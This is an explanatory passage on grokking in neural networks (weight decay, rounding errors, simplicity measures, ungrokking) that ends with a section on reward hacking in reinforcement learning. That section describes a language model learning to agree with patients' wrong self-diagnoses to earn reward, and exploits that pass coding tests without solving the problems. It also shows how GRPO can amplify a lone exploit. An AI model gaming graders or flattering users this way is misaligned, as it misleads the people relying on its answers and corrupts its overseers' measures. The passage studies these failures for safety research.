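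The proposed remedy, StableMax, replaces the softmax's e^x with x + 1 for scores of zero or more and 1/(1 − x) for negative scores. With scores of 20 and 0, the softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about two in a billion, which rounding removes. StableMax gives it 1/22, leaving a loss of about 0.047 and a gradient the computer can still represent. With this change and no weight decay, networks grokked on three standard tasks that they had previously only memorized, and their weight norms rose substantially as they did so.

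StableMax changes the primary objective as well as the rounding, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that rounding was the obstacle. In a cleaner test, Barron and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy but rewrote the calculation so that it never loses the small term. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61 percent, then fell to 23 percent when the margin hit the rounding limit, around step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85 percent.

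Adam causes the sudden fall. While nearly all the gradients are close to zero, its running estimate of their typical size shrinks too. When a few margins slip back below the limit, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by this very small estimate. The resulting step is large enough to damage the network.

In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points along the weight vector, which scales the outputs in a homogeneous network, and kept only the part that turns the vector. Test accuracy then reached 100 percent within 400 steps, with almost no lag behind training accuracy. This method is a kind of regularizer because it holds the norm roughly constant, but the remaining update comes entirely from the training loss.

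These results are hard to reconcile with the view that grokking is only a drift toward low norm, because the networks grokked while their norm was rising, driven by the training loss. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay mainly helps by keeping the outputs from growing until rounding errors stop the training. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which the loss scales them up. Once these two effects balance, the remaining update mostly changes the weights' direction. Networks that grokked with StableMax also showed a few strong frequencies, similar to the pattern Nanda and colleagues had found, although Prieto's team calls this evidence superficial.

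For training with squared loss, slow drift along the zero-loss set is still the better explanation, because the gradient of the loss is zero at a perfect fit. The rounding problem may matter little outside such experiments, since Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Conflicting results at zero weight decay

Fixing the arithmetic shows that grokking without weight decay is possible. Experiments with ordinary training recipes give a less consistent picture.

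Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers to do two or three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports experiments using the Adam optimizer on addition modulo 31. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on 80 of the 100 possible additions modulo 10.

| Study | Runs per setting | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
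|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 3 | No run grokked within 50,000 to 250,000 steps | All runs grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | 5 | No run grokked within 15,000 epochs | All runs grokked at strengths up to 0.003 |
| Ootani | 10 | 20 percent grokked | 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1, none at 1.0 |

Ootani reports ten runs for each setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27 percent. That figure matches a larger experiment at the same strength, where 81 of 300 runs grokked. The rates of 20 and 27 percent are too close to tell apart with so few runs at zero decay, but the rise to 90 percent is clear.

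The first two studies show that weight decay makes a large difference within the time allowed, but they are weaker evidence that grokking never happens without it. If 20 percent of runs without weight decay grokked, three runs would all fail to grok about half the time, and five runs about a third of the time.

Training time is another limitation. In Xu's two-task experiments, the networks needed about 13,000 steps at a weight decay strength of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1. With three tasks, one run at 0.1 took 232,400 steps to learn its last task. If networks without weight decay grok even more slowly, 250,000 steps might be too few. Rounding errors could also have stopped them permanently.

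The studies also don't all measure the same thing. Ootani counts a run as grokked if its accuracy on held-out examples ever reaches 70 percent. In these runs, training accuracy led held-out accuracy by at most a few tenths during the transition, with no long stretch of pure memorization. The two successes in ten at zero weight decay therefore show that a tiny network can generalize without it, but they don't reproduce the long delay grokking is known for.

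Ootani's other experiments show that single runs are a poor guide. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four only alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, yet it changed whether a run grokked in 49 of 300 cases. The total number of runs that grokked barely changed, from 74 to 81. Three striking effects that Ootani first saw in single runs disappeared when Ootani repeated the experiments with many random seeds.

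The decay strengths in the table aren't comparable between studies. A value of 1.0 gave Xu the fastest grokking but stopped Ootani's network from learning. Manir and Rupa found a much larger gap between their own two networks, where the best strength was 0.001 for a plain network trained with SGD and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW. Their sweep for the plain network started at 0.00001, so they showed that very weak decay works badly but didn't test zero decay.

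### Grokking in regression

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a regression network that grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularizer, while its norm rose. This conflicts with the later remark by Boursier and colleagues that regression can't grok without weight decay, although the two-phase theorem supports that remark.

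Their network had one hidden layer and had to learn the function ½(β·x)², which depends on the input x only through its component along a fixed direction, β. The team multiplied the network's output by a large number, α, which made the output very sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. The network can then fit much of its training data while its internal features stay close to their random starting state. Researchers call this *lazy* training. In the later, *rich* phase, the features themselves change.

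With D input numbers, learning the function well from the initial features takes on the order of D² training examples. A network that can find the direction β needs only on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 against 100, ignoring constant factors. With a number of examples in between, the network first fits its training data using the wrong features and performs badly on test data. It then slowly turns its hidden weights toward β, and the test loss falls. The delay between fitting the training data and this fall in test loss grows with α and disappears when α is small enough.

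Kumar and colleagues also showed this effect on modular arithmetic with squared loss, where the norm again increased. They define grokking by a delay between training and test loss instead of training and test accuracy, and say the first phase fits the data "albeit imperfectly". Their training loss was low but not zero when the late change began.

A theory from October 2026 shows why that matters. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model that must predict a label of +1 or −1 using squared loss. One input is a faint but perfect signal, equal to the label times a small number s. The other d inputs are random noise. The model's output is

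u·v·(signal) + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where u, v and the w's are weights and the z's are the noise inputs. Because the signal is faint and its coefficient is a product of two weights, the model learns to use it slowly. The noise weights adjust much faster, and by chance they can fit most of the training labels.

The outcome depends on whether d is smaller or larger than n, the number of training examples. If d is smaller, the noise inputs can't fit the labels exactly. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the best fit from noise alone gets nearly every training label right but still leaves about a tenth of the initial squared loss. This remaining error keeps producing a gradient on u and v, so their contribution to the prediction grows along an S-shaped curve, and test accuracy eventually rises without weight decay.

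The time scale of this growth is 1/(2s(1 − d/n)). For s = 0.01 and the numbers above, it is 500 time units, and a signal ten times as strong would shorten it to 50. The full delay also grows logarithmically as the signal's initial contribution gets smaller. If that contribution starts at 0.001 of its final value, the theory predicts that test accuracy will take about 4,250 time units to reach 95 percent.

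If d is larger than n, the noise can fit every label exactly. After that, no error is left to change the signal's weights, and test accuracy stays near 50 percent. Weight decay doesn't help here, because it also shrinks the signal's small contribution. Even when d is smaller, too much weight decay can keep the model from ever reaching the target accuracy, since a faint signal needs large weights.

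Boursier and colleagues are right that grokking requires weight decay in regression networks that fit their data exactly and train without noise. Kumar's experiment and Gning and Dohmatob's theory concern networks whose training loss can still fall, so the claim is too strong for regression in general, unless one defines grokking to begin only at zero loss. That definition would also exclude most of the famous classification experiments, whose loss never reaches zero.

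*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking also occurs in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), in the same two phases. The paper also notes that regression loss usually falls smoothly, with no clear plateau, so the point at which a model counts as having fitted its data is partly a matter of choice.

Kumar's explanation has limits. Prieto and colleagues confirmed that networks with one hidden layer can grok under squared loss without weight decay, but networks with more hidden layers did not generalize in the same settings at any value of α tested. Leftover training loss makes a late change possible, but that change may not lead to a solution that generalizes.

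### Late collapse without weight decay

A network that has grokked without weight decay can later lose its ability to generalize. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. They used squared loss and AdamW with weight decay set to zero, and began with weights eight times their normal size, which delays generalization. An earlier version, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), reported the same collapse.

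Training accuracy reached its maximum between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy rose later and peaked at around one million steps. It then fell to about 50 percent by the end, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The training data never changed, unlike in earlier cases where a network lost its general solution after researchers retrained it on a smaller dataset.

A second run started with weights only four times their normal size. Its mean test accuracy fell from 89 percent in its best phase to 62 percent in its last phase, while the mean weight norm rose from 17 to 28. With the original starting size and a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level.

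Prakash and Martin also looked at what the collapsed network had learned. When the network was near its best test accuracy, the strongest pattern in its first layer was a smooth ring. After the collapse, the strongest pattern resembled the digit 8, and a few individual weights had become extremely large. They interpret this as a new kind of memorization, in which the network stores prototypes of training images.

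Rounding errors in the softmax can't explain this result, because squared loss doesn't use a softmax and the team trained in 64-bit arithmetic. AdamW's rescaling of small gradients is a more likely contributor, with no weight decay to limit the growth of the weights. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

They also saw mean test accuracy fall from 97 percent to 68 percent in a transformer trained on modular addition. They don't state how much weight decay they used for it, so this case provides little evidence about the effect of removing weight decay. They write in their abstract that test accuracy collapses "back to chance" in both experiments, which overstates the fall, since chance would be about 10 percent for the digits and 1 percent for the addition task.

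Removing weight decay doesn't always do such damage. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had already grokked a task involving balanced brackets lost only 0.009 in accuracy when training continued without weight decay. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution after grokking but isn't needed to preserve it. That conclusion may depend on how long training continues, since Prakash and Martin's digit network was still at its best after a million steps.

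## Whether a lower norm means a simpler or a better solution

Hubinger counts grokking as evidence that training favours simple solutions. Weight decay favours a small norm, but a solution with a smaller norm is not always simpler. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by a second, w₂, returns its input unchanged whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The squared norm is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. Weight decay would move the network from the second setting to the first, a large change in the weights with almost no effect on the outputs.

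### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers call a trained network simple when its weights have a small norm, when the loss is flat around them, when the network has a short description, or when few directions in weight space affect the loss.

*Flatness*, which noisy gradients can favour, usually means low curvature. Like the norm, it can change while the function stays the same. For the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the total curvature at a perfect fit equals the squared norm of the weights. It is therefore about 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), although both settings give the same outputs.

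*Description length* goes back to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints a million random digits has to contain them all. No method can calculate this length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to networks. A network that has memorized random answers must contain all of them, whereas one that follows a simple rule should compress well even if it has many weights.

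The *local learning coefficient* is roughly a count of the directions in weight space that affect the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, explain it using the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most ε above its value at the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^k, where k is the learning coefficient. Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to k, one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

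For example, the loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² gives k = 1.5 when a, b and c are all positive. If c is zero, the third weight no longer affects the loss and k falls to 1. Multiplying a by a million would make the valley much steeper but leave k unchanged, so k doesn't measure curvature. In the two-weight network, k is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because only the product of the weights affects the loss.

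### Where these measures disagree

In modular arithmetic experiments, the norm, the compressed size and the learning coefficient all tend to fall as a network generalizes, so the results can't easily show which of them matters.

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four arithmetic operations modulo 113. Before compressing a network, they rounded its weights and removed weak components from its weight matrices, as long as this changed the loss by less than a set amount. The compressed size rose while a network memorized and fell as it generalized. Without regularization, the networks did not generalize and tended to stay hard to compress.

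Weight decay doesn't guarantee that a network has a short description, because it limits the size of the weights but not their precision. A positive weight of at most 1, stored in steps of 0.001, can carry about 10 bits of information. Halving its maximum size removes only one bit, whereas coarsening the steps to 0.1 removes more than six. Small weights can therefore still hold a lot of detail, and DeMoss and colleagues report that they did. The team got more compressible networks by adding two other regularizers to weight decay: random noise in the weights during training, which blurs fine detail, and a penalty on using many patterns at once.

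The result also depends on the compression method. When the team only rounded the weights, the rise and fall disappeared for the networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

Hoogland and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in a transformer with about 50,000 weights. They trained it to predict the next output in a series of input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the estimated learning coefficient fell while the weight norm rose. The curvature also rose from about step 120,000. While the coefficient was falling, many weights in the network's final normalization layer, which rescales its internal values, went to zero. The network's prediction came to depend on only a few internal dimensions, which they think explains part of the fall.

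It is also hard to say whether the network got better, because its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Since typical predictions were still improving, this is not a case of drift after the loss had saturated. The theory defines the learning coefficient only at a minimum, but the team estimated it throughout training. The experiment still gives a clear reason not to use the norm as a stand-in for the other measures.

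### Why memorizing costs more norm as the data grow

In modular arithmetic, the general rule usually has a smaller norm than the memorized answers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on the efficiency of *circuits*, the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. A circuit's *efficiency* is how strong an output it produces for a given norm.

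Suppose a network contains both a memorizing circuit and a general one, and adds their outputs. The training loss pushes both circuits to grow, while weight decay shrinks them. The more efficient circuit produces a larger margin for the same norm, so it ends up stronger when the two forces balance. If the memorizing circuit is quicker to learn but less efficient, it dominates at first and the general one replaces it later.

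Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made answer tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. The test loss fell late when the first table was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when the first table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both were equally quick to learn.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. If a network that already fits its training set gives the right answer to a newly added example, it can stay as it is. If it gives a wrong answer, it has to store the correct one, which takes extra norm. A memorizing circuit has to do this for almost every new example, whereas a general rule already covers them.

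Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each memorized answer adds 1 to the squared norm, while the general rule needs a squared norm of 1,000 however many examples there are. Memorization then has a lower norm than the rule with 500 examples, but a higher one with 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover, here 1,000 examples, the *critical dataset size*. It doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because the comparison involves only the two norms, but stronger weight decay should make the change from memorization to the rule faster.

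To measure separately how much norm memorizing and generalizing require, the team trained some networks on addition modulo 113 with random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large sets of correct answers and kept those in which more than 95 percent of the output came from the rotation mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had found. For a given output strength, the memorizing networks needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the generalizing networks stayed about the same. Results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than some of the generalizing ones.

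### Ungrokking

The theory predicts that a network can also lose a general rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full addition table until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on only part of the table. The general rule already gave the right answer to every example in this smaller dataset, but when the dataset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other examples fell to almost zero.

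Accuracy changed sharply from high to low as the dataset size varied, and the change happened at nearly the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. Results on other tasks were similar.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

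In grokking, continued training replaces memorized answers with a rule, and in ungrokking it does the reverse. The loss and regularizer are the same in both cases, and only the amount of data differs. In the late collapse that Prakash and Martin saw without weight decay, by contrast, the training data never changed. Ungrokking matters for the loophole argument because it means that late drift does not inherently lead toward the intended solution. The model moves toward whichever mechanism produces the training answers most efficiently, which could be a simple exploit.

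Ungrokking doesn't show that weight decay alone causes the change, because the training loss can also fall when a more efficient circuit takes over.

Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a built-in bias with an effect similar to that of weight decay. Prieto's team later observed networks grokking while their norm rose, which is compatible with this because efficiency can rise along with the total norm.

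Varma and colleagues also doubt that realistic models contain two such clearly separate groups of circuits. A language model needs many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and none of them alone fits all the training data. Efficiency is harder to define for such a model, and a critical dataset size would be too.

The total norm also includes weights the network needs to fit its data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a narrower measure that counts only the weight in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, like the (2, −1, −1) part of the three-weight network. The researchers compared nine ways of training a network on addition modulo 31. At the end of training, this norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the methods that led to grokking, and stayed between 26 and 135 for those that only memorized. But among runs with the same method, it did not predict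 which would generalize.

### Other regularizers prefer other solutions

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) studied two regularizers other than weight decay. A *sparsity* penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favours solutions in which many weights are zero. A *low-rank* penalty adds up the singular values of a weight matrix.

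A small made-up example shows how the preferred solutions differ. A network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs 2 and 1 and the answer 2, so it fits perfectly whenever

2w₁ + w₂ = 2.

| Weights | Norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Of all the perfect fits, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest norm and (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, so the norm rises as the network moves from the first setting to the second. If the true rule is to copy the first input, the sparsity penalty leads the network to it and weight decay does not. If the true rule is instead 0.8 times the first input plus 0.4 times the second, weight decay leads the network to it and the sparsity penalty moves the network away from it.

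Notsawo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights, weak regularization of any of these kinds produces the same fast and slow phases as weight decay. The slow drift leads toward the perfect fit with the lowest value of the regularizer and takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the regularization strength. The drift helps on new examples only if the regularizer is also low for the true rule.

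In one experiment, the model had to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a sparsity penalty, a learning rate η = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, the error on the measurements fell early. The error in the coefficients fell much later, as expected when 1/(ηβ) is a million steps.

Weight decay alone couldn't solve this problem. When the model started from large weights, its error in the coefficients still dropped suddenly late in training, but it settled on a wrong answer. The researchers call this "grokking without understanding". Weight decay had removed what was left of the large starting weights, leaving the fit with the smallest norm, which was not sparse. So a sudden late improvement doesn't prove that a network has found the right rule.

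Weight decay worked in the matrix-completion experiment of Boursier and colleagues because the network built its table as a product of two smaller ones. Notsawo and colleagues treated each entry of a table as a separate weight. In that setup, the hidden entries don't affect the training loss, so weight decay shrinks them to zero. With a low-rank penalty, however, the model recovered a 10×10 table of rank 2 from 70 of its entries.

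In the coefficient problem, too, writing each coefficient as a product of several weights let gradient descent find the sparse solution without an explicit penalty, provided the weights started small. A network's structure may therefore favor sparse solutions even when its designer adds no sparsity penalty.

All three regularizers also led to grokking in a network trained on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97, so weight decay isn't the only regularizer that leads to the general rule in this task. With the sparsity penalty, the ordinary norm rose even as the network generalized.

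### Changes that test accuracy doesn't show

A network's weights can move a long way while its behaviour stays nearly the same. This complicates the loophole argument, which depends on long training moving a network far from its early solutions. Two experiments from 2026 show what can change inside a network whose behaviour barely changes.

In the bracket experiment in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, removing weight decay after grokking barely lowered accuracy. A small transformer learned from only 50 sequences to give the nesting depth at each position. After it had grokked, training continued from the same point with each of four strengths of weight decay. A *linear probe* then predicted the depth from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

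| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Linear probe score | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

Without weight decay, the norm grew to more than twice its value under unchanged decay. Accuracy fell slightly, but no more than it did with decay at half its original strength, so there is no clear trend in accuracy at low decay strengths.

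The probe score changed much more. A small neural network used as a probe could predict the depth with a score of about 0.99 in every case, so the information was always there. Stronger weight decay changed how the network encoded the depth, so that a weighted sum could no longer predict it well. The networks with a lower norm were therefore harder to interpret with the simplest probe. The paper suggests using strong weight decay until a network groks, then reducing it to make the network easier to inspect.

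Removing weight decay also made the network's attention less even. The general solution counts brackets by averaging over all the earlier ones. Without weight decay, the network shifted slightly toward attention patterns tied to particular positions, which are typical of memorizing networks, but test accuracy barely changed.

The second experiment concerns how many neurons carry out the same computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks on addition modulo 31 with Adam and weight decay. The first hidden layer had 256 neurons, but only about 154 were effectively in use. This number is based on the strength of each neuron's outgoing weights. If 100 neurons had equally strong weights and the rest had none, it would be 100.

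They then changed the learning rule so that the gradients for each neuron's incoming weights had the same size before they reached Adam. The effective number rose to about 254. The network still used the rotation method, and its norm and training loss stayed within a few percent of their previous values. Test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

The cause was the balance between the gradient and weight decay in each neuron. In these experiments, weight decay was part of the gradient that Adam rescales. If a neuron received only a small gradient from the loss, weight decay dominated its updates and the neuron fell out of use. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay had the same effect on the number of neurons in use. The outcome can therefore depend on how a regularizer enters the update as well as on its strength.

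The team also changed the learning rule after a network had already grokked. The weights then reorganized substantially, with almost no visible change in behaviour. Within 300 epochs, the effective share of neurons rose from 60 percent to more than 95 percent, while test accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

The effect may be small in current language models, since developers usually train them with AdamW. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24 percent of neurons were nearly unused when weight decay was part of the gradient, compared with 0.9 percent with AdamW.

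Two networks that give the same answers can still respond differently to losing neurons. The researchers removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy most. Test accuracy fell below 50 percent after 23 removals in the concentrated network and after 61 in the distributed one. When they instead removed the neurons with the weakest outgoing weights first, the concentrated network could lose 62 percent of its neurons and keep its accuracy above 90 percent, while the distributed network could lose only 20 percent.

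The concentrated network also learned a new task faster. When the team retrained both networks on subtraction, the concentrated one reached 90 percent accuracy in 640 epochs, while the distributed one took 1,540, slightly more than a network trained from scratch. Much of the advantage came from the concentrated network's unused neurons, which it could use for the new task. In a separate comparison, removing those neurons before retraining left its accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the time it needed to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs.

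## Reward left to gain and the pull toward exploits

In the grokking experiments, networks kept changing after they had learned to answer every training example correctly. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy usually still has reward to gain, and an exploit may be the easiest way to gain it.

### Slack and exploit advantage

Let J(π) be the average training reward that a policy π earns, and J_max the highest average that any policy could earn on the same tasks. The *slack* of the current policy is

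s = J_max − J(π),

and the *exploit advantage* of an exploit e is

a = J(e) − J(π).

An exploit can't earn more than J_max, so the exploit advantage a is never larger than the slack s. When slack is zero, no exploit can have a positive advantage. But slack can be large even when no exploit has a positive advantage, if the only way to earn the missing reward is to get better at the task.

Suppose a model solves 60 percent of its coding problems and earns 1 for each. Its slack is 0.4. An exploit that passes the tests on every problem has an exploit advantage of 0.4, while one that works on only half of them has an exploit advantage of −0.1. The advantage also varies by problem. Neither exploit gains anything on a problem the model always solves, but either gains a full point on a problem the model never solves, if the exploit works there. A policy that used the second exploit only on unsolved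 problems would therefore still raise its average reward.

An exploit can raise reward if it scores higher than the current policy, even when the intended behavior would score higher still. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer patients' questions. A correct diagnosis received a reward of 1, and a wrong one that matched the patient's own suggestion received 0.5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so agreeing every time would score 0.75 on average, and a model that was right less than about three quarters of the time could gain by agreeing. The model did learn to agree with patients who were wrong, even though correct answers received a higher reward.

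A policy with only two options shows how the exploit advantage enters the training update. With probability q the policy uses the exploit and earns r_E. Otherwise it attempts the task and earns r_H on average, so J = q·r_E + (1 − q)·r_H. If an adjustable number z sets the probability through q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient of the reward is

dJ/dz = q(1 − q)(r_E − r_H) = q·a.

The exploit becomes more likely when a is positive and less likely when a is negative. The push is also proportional to q, so a policy that never tries the exploit gets no push toward it, however much reward the exploit would earn.

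If r_E = 1 and r_H = 0.6, a policy that uses the exploit once in 1,000 responses (q = 0.001) has an exploit advantage of almost 0.4 but a gradient of only 0.0004. At q = 0.5, the exploit advantage has halved to 0.2, but the gradient is 0.1, about 250 times as large. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

An exploit may also never appear. Wong and colleagues drew 256 responses at each step, or 102,400 in a run of 400 steps. If an exploit has a constant one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, it has about a 10 percent chance of turning up in such a run and about a 64 percent chance in a run ten times as long. Longer training can make exploits more likely simply by drawing more samples.

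When the exploit advantage is zero, as when six correct programs and two exploits all earn 1, the reward makes the exploits neither more nor less likely. Other factors, such as a regularizer that favours the simpler policy, then determine whether the exploits spread. A policy can also keep changing when rewards don't differ, for example when training continues on a single example it has already solved.

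A negative exploit advantage makes the exploit rarer. The advantage is usually negative because the exploit doesn't work reliably, but a large enough penalty for detected exploits also makes it negative.

### Where slack comes from

Most of the reward left to gain comes from tasks the model can't yet solve reliably. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 215,608 mathematics problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model solved 7.2 percent of them every time, so almost 93 percent left some reward to gain, including the 4.0 percent it never solved.

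This kind of slack shrinks as the model gets better at the task, but the slack left by a faulty grader remains however skilled the model becomes. If 5 percent of problems have wrong answers in their tests, a perfect programmer earns an average reward of 0.95, and only an exploit can earn the rest. The coding problems in *Shallow Beliefs* were an extreme case because all their tests had wrong answers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model answers questions about the colours of objects. Some of the questions have no objectively correct answer, so the reward for the intended behaviour levels off below 1.

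Graders can also mark down good work for its form. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that training systems usually penalize responses that exceed the length limit, even if the reasoning is sound. When the developers ignored cut-off responses instead, their model's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36 percent. They also rewrote their training problems so every answer was a whole number, because a program can misread more complicated formulas.

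A *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to score responses, often has no maximum score, so some other response can nearly always score higher. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top response will then typically score about 3.2 above the average because of error alone. With a million such responses, the figure rises to about 4.9. A policy that learns whatever the top responses have in common earns more reward without producing better responses.

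Researchers call this *over-optimization*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate the large one. As they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

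Over-optimization doesn't always involve a distinct exploit. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that observing over-optimization isn't enough to identify its cause. It can result from selecting for random error, as in the example above, or from a loophole that the policy uses systematically.

Rewarding brevity leaves reward to gain even on problems the model always solves. In DAPO's training, the length penalty began at 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grew steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens lost half a point. *DARE* (2026) gives shorter correct answers more credit on problems the model already solves reliably. An exploit that earns the same correctness reward as honest work can then have a positive exploit advantage, because returning a stored answer takes fewer tokens than working it out.

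### How developers keep slack open

Many developers now choose training problems so that the model always has something left to learn. DAPO's *dynamic sampling* draws several responses to each problem and discards the problem for that step if the responses are all right or all wrong. It then draws more problems until the batch is full. With this change, the model's AIME score rose from 42 to 50 percent.

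Other recipes filter the problems before training begins. *Act Wisely* (2026) keeps only those on which eight attempts give both successes and failures, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) removes problems that the model already solves frequently. These filters don't guarantee slack later, because the model may learn to solve the remaining problems every time. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage that adjusts difficulty during training. Each type of task starts at a difficulty where the model succeeds half the time, and the developers update the difficulty as its success rate changes. The average slack on those tasks therefore stays near one half as the model improves.

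Such methods concentrate training on the problems where an exploit could still raise the reward. They offer little protection on problems the model never solves. Dynamic sampling discards a problem when all attempts fail, but if one attempt succeeds through an exploit, the problem stays in the batch and the exploit is the only attempt rewarded.

Leaving the model more reward to gain doesn't always help it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further gains once accuracy had peaked, around step 75. Still, developers now try to keep training runs from exhausting the available reward.

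Language model pretraining, in which models learn to predict ordinary text, also normally ends with room to improve on its primary objective. Developers usually stop when the planned computation or data runs out, while the loss is still falling slowly. The loss could never reach zero anyway, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training long after saturation, as in grokking experiments, is therefore unusual at both stages.

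### How GRPO turns reward differences into updates

The size of the push toward an exploit also depends on how the training method uses the reward. A popular choice for language models is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Like the earlier example with eight programs, it favours responses that score above the average of their group, but it also divides by the spread of the rewards. A response with reward R gets the value

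(R − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards are spread out. Researchers call this value the response's advantage, but "standardized reward" avoids confusion with exploit advantage.

If each reward is 1 or 0 and k of the G responses succeed, then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. For seven successes out of eight, μ is 0.875 and σ is about 0.33. Each success gets 0.125/0.33, or about +0.38, and the failure gets −0.875/0.33, or about −2.65.

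| Successes out of 8 | Each success | Each failure | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Eight successes or eight failures still give no signal, because the formula would divide zero by zero and implementations treat the result as zero. If an exploit is the only success in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

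A policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time rarely produces a mixed group. About 92 percent of its groups of eight contain only successes, and about 7.5 percent contain exactly one failure, which still gets an advantage of −2.65. Reward pressure fades near saturation mainly because fewer groups produce any update. Averaged over all the problems in Bay and Yearick's data, 44 percent of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups would lower that share, but the 11.2 percent of problems that the model had always or never solved would give no signal at any group size.

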